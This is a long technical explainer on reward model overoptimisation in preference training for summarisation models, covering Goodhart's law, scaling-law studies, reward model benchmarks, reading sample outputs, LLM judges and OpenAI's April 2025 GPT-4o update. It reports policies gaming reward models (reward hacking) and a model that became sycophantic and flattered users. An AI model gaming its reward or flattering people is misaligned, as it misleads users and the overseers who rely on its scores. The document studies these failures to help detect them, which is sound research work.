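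Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur without the length penalty. The researchers prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the new problem may appear only in what the policy writes after training. They reviewed 30 published papers on reducing biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out.

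## When does a higher reward score stop meaning better summaries?

A reward model's mistakes become more serious when a policy trains on its scores. A summary can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more likely. Early in training, the policy's summaries mostly do improve, so its score and its win rate rise together. Later it may write more and more summaries that the reward model overrates, and their quality falls. This overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

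### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model has only three possible outputs for a prompt. The reward score is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that happened to please raters:

| Output | How often the model writes it | Chance that it is acceptable | Irrelevant feature | Reward score |
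|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model gives its highest score to C, the worst output. This mistake is hard to notice before training. If researchers draw two different outputs from the summarisation model, they nearly always get A and B, so the reward model scores the better one higher about 92% of the time. Only about 4% of random pairs contain C, so raters would have few chances to correct its score.

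Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the acceptability at the start and at the end, and the rows between them follow from the same formula:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of output C | Average reward score | Average acceptability |
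|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 82% |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 78% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 55% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 40% |

The score rises in every row, but acceptability peaks and then falls below its starting level. A scores 0.14 higher than B, so even mild optimisation moves probability from B to A, which is a real improvement. C scores only 0.02 higher than A, so it replaces A as the most likely summary only under strong optimisation.

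A real policy can write far more than three summaries, and each overrated one may be much rarer than C. The reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries. Its training did not correct its scores for summaries very unlike these, and a policy optimised for higher scores will tend to produce such summaries.

### What did raters see in 2020?

To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty. They asked human raters to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries, then compared the win rates with those that the reward scores predicted.

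Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the win rate fell short of the reward model's prediction and then declined. Eventually, policies with higher reward scores produced summaries that raters liked less.

A smaller penalty lets a policy move further from the supervised model. Three policies trained against this reward model with penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. The researchers also published samples from a policy that had reached 250. Their two final policies, trained against a later reward model, ended at 18 for the smaller and 14 for the larger. Both beat the reference summaries, but a policy can still do that after its summaries have started to get worse, so their win rates don't show that training stopped at the best point.

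The researchers also tested best-of-N, which needs no training. They drew N summaries of a post from the 1.3B supervised model, kept the one with the highest score, and increased N up to 2,048. This amounts to a new policy whose KL divergence from the supervised model is:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the supervised model's summaries that score lower than a particular summary. Best-of-N is N·u^(N−1) times as likely as the supervised model to return that summary. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the summaries that best-of-N returns, which equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. It is 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. To reach the larger final policy's divergence of 14, best-of-N would need more than three million summaries of each post.

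The researchers ran the same test with three reward models and with ROUGE, for which they chose the summary that overlapped most with the reference. Raters' preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. A learned reward is therefore a better target than word overlap, although a policy can overoptimise either.

When best-of-N and policies trained with reinforcement learning had the same average reward score, raters found their summaries about equally good, even though the trained policies had a much larger KL divergence from the supervised model. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation. For example, a divergence of 10 might be extreme for best-of-N but moderate for reinforcement learning.

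### Replacing the raters with a large reward model

Researchers need many human votes to find where the win rate peaks. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 65% to 60% between two checkpoints, they need about 1,470 independent comparisons with the baseline for each checkpoint. Tracing whole curves for many reward models would take many times more.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of outputs, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They used 90,000 of these preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a policy against each smaller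 reward model and measured how the policy's gold score changed. The prompts were instructions of many kinds, and most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method of optimisation. They measured distance as d = √KL and set the gold score to zero at the start. The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. The peaks follow from setting each curve's slope to zero:

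| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

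Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so a policy could gain more before its quality began to fall. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size. Of the two policies tested, the one with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its two scores was nearly the same. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the reward model's mistakes any faster.

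The two constants may reflect two kinds of error. Suppose a reward score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting high scores then partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score, so quality rises on average only half as much as the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues argue that noise of this kind makes α smaller than the slope of the reward score. They attribute the later fall in quality, and so most of β, to mistakes that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

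Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve a policy and to overoptimise it. This fits the raters' judgements from 2020. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The main limitation is that no person judged any of the outputs. If a policy exploits a mistake that the gold model shares with the smaller one, such as scoring confident statements too highly, the gold score will rise when it should fall. The two are likely to share some mistakes because both are GPT-3 models and the smaller one was trained on the gold model's labels. The experiments also leave out the errors of human raters. The curves show how overoptimisation develops, but for these reasons a developer can't use them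 to find a safe divergence for a summarisation model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for DPO and related methods, which train without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. But the result suggests that dropping the reward model isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation.

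### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where true quality is normally distributed, they prove this limit on how much a policy can gain:

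gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the original model's outputs, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the compared outputs that would also suit a new prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the new prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of each could do no better than choose the best one, and the expected maximum of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

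More comparisons therefore bring quickly diminishing returns. With p = 1 and the roughly 65,000 comparisons from 2020, doubling the data would raise this limit by about 3%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, because KL beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the limit further. For the 2020 data, that point is about 12 if p is 1 and about 7 if p is 0.01. Nobody knows the right value of p for summaries, and reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than the ideal selection in the proof, so these numbers don't show that the final policies, with KLs of 14 and 18, were optimised too far.

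To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They used best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. A curve in √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and for about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the choices. A curve in log M fitted equally well for the smallest reward model, so the results firmly support very slow growth in the gain but not one particular curve. As in the 2022 experiments, no people judged the outputs, and the researchers only selected or reweighted existing responses, without training a policy.

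### Can ratings predict the gain before training?

Developers would like to know how much people will benefit from optimisation before they pay for it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a method called PACE, which estimates this from a set of outputs that several people have each rated:

gain in human rating ≈ A·√KL + B·KL

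The quantity A measures how well the reward score tracks quality at the start. It equals √2 times the correlation between the scores and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. Raising the average score by a small amount, s standard deviations, takes a KL of about s²/2, so a small KL raises the score by about √(2·KL) standard deviations, which is where the √2 comes from. The correlation determines how much of that rise carries over to quality.

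B describes how this changes as optimisation favours higher scores. Let z be the reward score in standard deviations from its average, and J the human rating minus its average:

B = E[J·z²] − ⅔ · E[J·z] · E[z³]

The first part is positive if outputs with unusually high or low scores are better than average, and negative if they are worse. The second part corrects for scores that are not symmetrical around their average. If A is positive and B is negative, people benefit at first but the benefit begins to level off. Two reward models can have the same correlation with ratings, and so the same A, but different values of B.

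Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 with the reward score, which makes A 0.71, and suppose B is −0.5. At a KL of 0.10, PACE predicts a gain of 0.22 − 0.05, or about 0.17 points.

The formula has the same shape as Gao's best-of-N curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the results of heavy optimisation, including the fall in quality. PACE instead calculates A and B from ratings of ordinary outputs, before any optimisation, and a negative B does not mean that quality will eventually fall.

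One of the main tests used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with repeated human ratings. In 32 cases, the researchers treated one rater's scores as the reward and the other raters' average as true quality. They estimated A and B from 30% of the summaries, predicted the gain on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. PACE's predictions had smaller errors than predictions based on A alone, predictions based on the reliability of the ratings, or a prediction of no gain. PACE also did better than these alternatives on translations and stories, and when GPT-4o's scores of the SummEval summaries were the reward. More flexible statistical methods with the same information did about as well.

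All of these tests stayed at or below a KL of 0.10. Just choosing the better of two summaries gives a KL of 0.19 under the best-of-N formula. The 2020 policies trained with a penalty weight of 0.05 ended between 14 and 19. At a KL of 14, the predicted loss in the example above would be more than 4 points, which is impossible for an average summary on a 5-point scale. Choi, Nam and Lee make no claims about this range.

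The SummEval tests also only reweighted existing summaries, and the estimation and test summaries could come from the same articles and summarisers. When the researchers trained a policy with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model, the policy gained about half as much as the ideal reweighting at the same KL. A team may be able to use PACE to decide whether a reward model is worth using for very gentle selection, but not to decide when to stop a normal training run.

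### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

The reward model that most often picks the better of two texts can still be a poor choice for training. In Gans's example, the reward model is right about 92% of the time but leads to the worst output under strong optimisation. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs depends mostly on common texts, whereas training can depend on a few rare ones with very high scores.

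RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, across 2,985 prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared RewardBench scores with the results of training on the reward models. Among the top reward models, higher scores went with worse results. RewardBench may still separate good reward models from poor ones, since this correlation covers only the top few. But its scores were misleading for choosing between strong candidates, which is where developers most need help.

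The same researchers built a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to better predict the results of training. It includes preferences from a wide range of people and has 18,593 prompts with 113,836 responses. There are about six responses per prompt, so the benchmark can test whether a reward model picks the best of several responses, not only the better of two.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) responded to the same problem by using new human-written prompts instead of prompts from existing tests. They report that scores on their benchmark correlate highly with performance in later use, and that reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases, in most of which the reward model must choose one good response from four.

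The number of options may account for much of the 20-point drop. A reward model that ranks a pair of responses correctly 90% of the time would rank the best response above three rejected ones about 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Choosing from four responses is closer to best-of-N than a single comparison is, which may help to explain why it correlates better with later performance. It is still much milder optimisation than training a policy.

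The benchmark's six categories cover facts, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties, but not summaries. A developer of a summarisation model could use the benchmark to reject weak reward models, then train a policy with each of the remaining two or three and have raters compare the policies' summaries.

Gao and colleagues suggested more generally that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons can withstand the same amount of optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. All the comparisons in their experiments came from one gold model and one kind of policy, so held-out error should be a better guide there than across reward models from different developers.

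### How well do the remedies work?

Developers can limit KL divergence with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. In the 2022 experiments, the two methods gave about the same gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. Developers who use a penalty therefore still have to find out where to stop.

A KL limit that is safe for one reward model may be too loose for another. In Gans's example, the policy that always writes C has a KL of log 50, or 3.9, well below the larger 2020 policy's KL of 14. A small change in KL can also alter a policy's behaviour greatly if it affects the few words that matter most.

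**Collecting fresh comparisons.** If raters compare the latest policy's summaries, they can mark down whatever the reward model has begun to overrate. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of dividing a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

gain = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula predicts that four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of a single run at the distance where the single run peaks. That is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round and uses the curve at short distances, where it is least reliable. The formula also implies that new rounds reduce only the losses from moving too far, not those from random noise.

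In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,600 fresh comparisons to the data for their final reward model after training the one used in their overoptimisation test. About 12,000 of these included at least one summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model. With the same penalty weight, the smaller final policy reached a divergence of 18, close to the 19 reached by a policy trained against the earlier reward model. The researchers had also cleaned the data and improved the training settings, so any difference in quality between these policies can't show how much the fresh comparisons helped.

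A developer can train several reward models and use their average or lowest score as the reward. If each of five reward models had an independent 10% chance of overrating a summary, all five would overrate only one summary in 100,000. But reward models trained on the same votes tend to share mistakes, such as a preference for length, and a policy can still exploit those. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others whose title adds that they "do not eliminate reward hacking".

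The 2024 work on DPO and related methods also tested a correction for length bias during training. The correction changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. This fits the side effects that Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalised length.

Researchers can keep a second reward model for evaluation. The policy never trains on this model's scores, so exploiting a mistake that only the first reward model makes will not raise them. In the experiment on Meta's chatbot, a separate reward model for helpfulness showed a drop that the rise in hearts would have hidden.

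The second reward model is most useful if it was trained on different raters' votes and started from a different language model, because it is then less likely to share the first one's mistakes. Developers should also avoid using it to choose among dozens of checkpoints, since the winner would score highest partly because the model overrates it. The second score can instead help them decide when to pay for human votes. If the training score keeps rising while the second score levels off, the developer can have raters compare summaries from the current checkpoint and an earlier one, and go back to the earlier checkpoint if the raters prefer its summaries.

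## What can reading sample outputs show, and what can it not?

A developer who suspects overoptimisation can also read some of the policy's summaries. This takes minutes, and a handful of summaries is enough to reveal severe damage.

Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries by the policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250. The original posts cover unrelated subjects, such as wanting to learn gymnastics, a broken fridge and being tired of questions about old scars, but all eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght", and the words "dumbass" and "pls". The summary about the fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

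The researchers note that these summaries still give the rough gist of the posts. A rater who saw only one might take it for a clumsy imitation of an angry writer, but anyone who reads several will notice the repetition. The reward score does not reveal this, because the policy learned these phrases by being rewarded for them. Six of the eight summaries also mention a compromise that somebody tried or offered, while none of the reference summaries does. The policy probably made up most of these compromises, though a reader would have to check the posts to be sure.

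Reading can also expose a mistake in the training code. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training a policy to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful way when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward usually leads to gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language. In effect it maximised this quantity:

R = −r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

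Here ρ is the original language model. Training pushed the policy towards fluent text with the lowest possible score. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced only that kind of text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a training run in which a bug led the model to write sexually explicit text. It suggests giving raters something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. Raters could only pick the best of four continuations, and the data from those choices didn't show when all four were explicit. One person reading five samples partway through the run would have seen that something was wrong.

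### Why did raters prefer an article's opening sentences?

Reading sample outputs can also explain an unexpected score. When raters in 2020 scored the opening sentences of news articles above the reference summaries, Stiennon and colleagues read the 20 of 143 cases where the gap was at least three points, along with the raters' explanations. They agreed with the raters, because most of those references left out a key point and half added facts that were not in the article. Raters preferred the reference by a similar margin in only seven of the 143 cases. Leaving out the 20 cases would have improved the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, most of the average gap.

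One of the paper's examples shows the pattern. A Dutch company had hired a pair of pole-dancing robots to attract people to its event in London. The reference summary says that the robots are made from old car parts and have CCTV cameras for heads, but it mentions neither the company nor the event. A reader who had seen the headline would know about both. The reference scored 3, while the article's first three sentences scored 7.

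The researchers knew which summary was the reference, and the raters' explanations may have influenced them. They also don't report a similar reading of the seven opposite cases. Their findings explain why some references did so badly, but the researchers would have needed a random sample to show how common the two faults are among all references.

### A procedure for reading samples

A developer who wants to compare two summarisation models by reading could proceed like this:

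1. Decide how many posts to read, and have a program draw them at random from the kind of text that the model will have to summarise.
2. Have both models summarise every post, and add the reference summary. Remove the names and shuffle the order.
3. Read each summary before its post and note what it seems to mean. Then check every statement against the post, and look for important points that the summary leaves out.
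4. Record each fault by type, such as a missing key point, an invented fact, a mix-up of people or a copied sentence. Quote the faulty words and the passage that contradicts them.
5. Sort the summaries by model, still without names, and read each group in one sitting to find repeated phrases.
6. As a separate set, read the summaries with the highest and lowest reward scores.

Reading the last set is a quick way to find the reward model's mistakes. A bad summary with a very high score may show what the policy will learn next, and a good summary with a very low score may show what the policy will stop doing. The developer should not add these summaries to the random ones when counting faults, because they were chosen for being unusual.

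Random selection also prevents selective quotation. Stiennon and colleagues say how they chose many of their printed examples. They picked one post because it was short, picked one difficult comparison from a group of ten, and printed others without selecting them. In three of the unselected examples, raters gave the larger preference-trained model 5, 7 and 7 for overall quality, and the supervised model of the same size 3, 2 and 7. Someone promoting the preference-trained model could quote only the second example, where the supervised model repeated the post's title, while a sceptic could quote only the third, where the two models scored the same.

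Hiding the models' names matters because researchers usually hope the new model is better. Ziegler and colleagues regularly judged their models' outputs themselves, since they trusted themselves to do the task honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing the results. The only ones they published were their accuracy checks on 30 texts from each dataset. Hiding the names doesn't help much if one model has an obvious style, so a second reader with no stake in the result is also useful.

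### How rare a fault can a reader find?

If a fault occurs in a share p of summaries, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random samples is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of summaries with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 50 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

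Reading fifty samples will almost certainly reveal a common fault but will often miss a rare one. Reading 299 samples at four minutes each would take about 20 hours. In a service that produces a million summaries a day, the rarest fault in the table would occur 1,000 times a day, and the developer would probably never see it by reading samples.

Finding no faults in a sample doesn't mean that the model makes none. A developer who has read 50 faultless summaries can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 6%. This limit is the rate p at which 50 summaries would all be faultless only 5% of the time, and solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives 5.8%. For n faultless summaries, the limit is approximately 3/n.

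Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Suppose a reader finds one invented fact in 50 summaries by the old model and three in 50 by the new one. Even if both models invent facts equally often, four errors will split three to one or more unevenly about 62% of the time.

A small sample can still show a large difference between models. In the 2019 accuracy checks on Reddit posts, 26 of the copying policy's 30 summaries were accurate, compared with eight of the supervised model's 30. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 70% to 95% and 14% to 44%, so 30 samples were enough to show that the copying policy was more accurate. A third model, which combined supervised and preference training, had 11 accurate summaries out of 30, which is too close to eight to show that it was more accurate than the supervised model.

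### Which errors does a reader overlook?

The formula assumes that the reader notices every fault. A reader who notices only half of them and reads 50 samples has a 39% chance of finding a fault that appears in 2% of outputs, the same chance a perfect reader has of finding one that appears in 1%.

False statements are easy to miss because they often sound natural. Ziegler and colleagues describe the summaries of their supervised and untrained models as plausible-looking but frequently false. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. Someone who read only the summaries would have rated these models much higher than the accuracy checks justified.

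People write such sentences too. In one of the posts from 2020, a young man has taken a girl out several times, but she turned her cheek when he tried to kiss her, and he wonders whether she sees him only as a friend. In his own summary, he wrote "Feelings were obviously mutual". That sentence looks wrong only to someone who has read the post. A rater who had read it gave the summary 4 out of 7 for accuracy.

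Readers can miss errors even when they have the source. In another example, airline staff removed a family from a plane after their 19-month-old daughter became upset. An untuned model's summary included the words "their son refused to wear a seatbelt". The rater gave it 6 for accuracy, although the instructions allowed at most 5 for a summary with any false statement. Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing in the summary shows that something is missing.

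### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The results from users were good, but some of the company's own testers had doubts. OpenAI trusted the user results and released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

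The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and an A/B test on a small number of users. The A/B test recorded users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. Experienced staff also talked at length with the model, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". They compared its behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should act, but also relied on their own judgement and taste.

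The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its checks before release did not include a test for it.

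The company then considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It decided to launch because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

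OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the other, gives the cause as too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, the company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy, let more people test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In the later account, OpenAI added that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run a trial with volunteers before release.

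Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automatic tests and A/B tests override the vibe checks. The testers had noticed something that the other measures missed, so in this case he is right. But one case can't show how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

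The form of the testers' reports may also have mattered. A comment like "the model feels off" is hard to weigh against an A/B test. A note that the model had praised a bad plan in 12 of 40 conversations, with the conversations attached, would have been much harder to dismiss. When testers have only a vague impression, a developer can delay the release for a few days and ask them to look for examples.

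The user results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up marks and then counted thumbs-up marks in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on the test. Users can also like an answer that harms them. Someone encouraged to make a rash decision may give the answer a thumbs-up long before finding out how the decision turns out. Summaries offer less opportunity for flattery than personal advice, but a user who reads only the summary may approve an invented fact.

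### Attempts to make reading systematic

A reader's impressions are hard to count and hard for others to reproduce. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by having language models do the reading. GPT-4o looks at small batches of paired outputs from two models and proposes traits on which the models differ, such as how formal or friendly they are. Two other language models then judge which output in each pair has more of each trait. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and an answer that changes with the order counts as no difference.

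The program drops traits that the two judges rarely agree on or that hardly distinguish the models. It then searches for new traits in the pairs where it still can't identify which model wrote which output. Finally, it uses a regression to test how well the traits predict which model wrote an output and how people voted.

Dunlap and colleagues applied this method to Chatbot Arena votes between Llama 3 70B and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. These traits predicted which model wrote an output with 80% accuracy, but predicted the human vote with only about 61% accuracy. A ready-made list of ten common traits predicted the votes equally well. The method therefore describes how two models differ well, but explains little of why people prefer one of them. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that a trait may only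 correlate with the real reason for a vote, and that running the program twice can produce different traits.

Dunlap and colleagues compared the program with 200 people who, in an earlier study, had read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans. Those readers had found ten differences, and the program found eight of them. One of the two it missed was that GPT-3.5 may invent facts, which is one of the most important things to know about a summarisation model. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked this because it has the same weakness.

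They also tested the program on news summaries by two models, Cohere's Command X and TNLG v2. The program found that Command X wrote clear introductions and conclusions and included more specific examples, while TNLG v2 wrote choppy sentences. Command X won 71% of the comparisons, and these traits predicted the winner 61% of the time. But language models judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether the traits matter to human readers.

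Most informal testing is less organised. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and 82% said they had tested models by trying their own prompts. The most common methods were using tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. In the same survey, 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what they expected from its benchmark scores. The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons of models, from sources such as blogs and video reviews. They concluded that people adapt the tasks and the standards they judge by to their own needs, which helps to explain why two careful testers can prefer different models.

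To imitate this, they had a language model rewrite programming problems for four invented users, and had other language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. An answer that solved the problem beat one that didn't, and the judges' preferences decided the other cases. When judged for a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons on the original problems, but in 77% on problems rewritten for that user. Its win rate was 6% on neutrally reworded problems, so the change was not simply due to different wording. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions unless the prompt called for more, while the smaller model explained its code like a tutor.

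Six graduate students checked some of these judgements. On 24 comparisons with the original problems, they agreed with the language models 89% of the time and with each other 94% of the time. Agreement is probably lower in typical cases, because the researchers left out long answers and pairs on which fewer than two of the language models agreed. On eight comparisons with rewritten problems, agreement was low, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. It is therefore uncertain whether real beginners would share the preference behind the rise from 3% to 77%.

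## Can a language model replace the human raters, alone or corrected by a few of them?

Itzhak and colleagues used *LLM judges* to evaluate programming answers. An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to choose the better of two outputs. It can compare thousands of summaries for much less than raters would cost, but its choices are useful only if they match the choices people would make.

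### How does an LLM judge produce a win rate?

A program sends the judge each post with two summaries in random order and a question, such as which summary covers the important points better. The judge replies with a choice, often with a few sentences explaining it. The program then calculates the win rate from these choices.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also describes a method in which the judge scores one answer at a time. This takes fewer judgements when there are many models. But single scores may miss small differences, and they probably change more than comparisons do when the developer switches judges.

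The news summaries that Shaib and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison of the two methods. People preferred one model overall in each of 36 cases, which covered three pairs of models, three datasets and four questions. GPT-4, which ranked the summaries under the same instructions as the human readers, picked the same model in 78% of cases. G-Eval, which has a language model score each summary separately, did so in only 44%. But GPT-4's result is not impressive, because ROUGE also reached 78% just by counting shared words. GPT-4 was also judging some of its own work, since it had written a third of the summaries.

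A reward model learns from thousands of human comparisons and returns only a number. An LLM judge doesn't need that training, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt. The judge can also give reasons for its choice, which can point a reader to a possible error but don't prove how it reached that choice.

The policy also doesn't usually train on the judge's choices, so it has no chance to learn the judge's mistakes. This protection disappears if the developer uses the judge as the reward. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use judges' verdicts for reward modelling in reinforcement learning and for filtering training data. A policy trained this way can overoptimise against the judge just as it can against a reward model, so the developer needs human raters, or at least a different judge, to check the policy's win rate.

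### How closely did GPT-4 match people on Reddit posts?

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on the TL;DR dataset. They used GPT-4 to calculate their main win rates and checked its judgements against those of human volunteers.

This check compared summaries from three models with those from the same baseline, a policy trained with PPO that always chose the most probable next token. The first model was trained with DPO, and the second was the supervised model. The third was the same PPO policy choosing tokens much more randomly, which made its summaries a lot worse.

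GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important information. With this prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that also asked it to consider concision.

| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO with more randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |
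| Win rate, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
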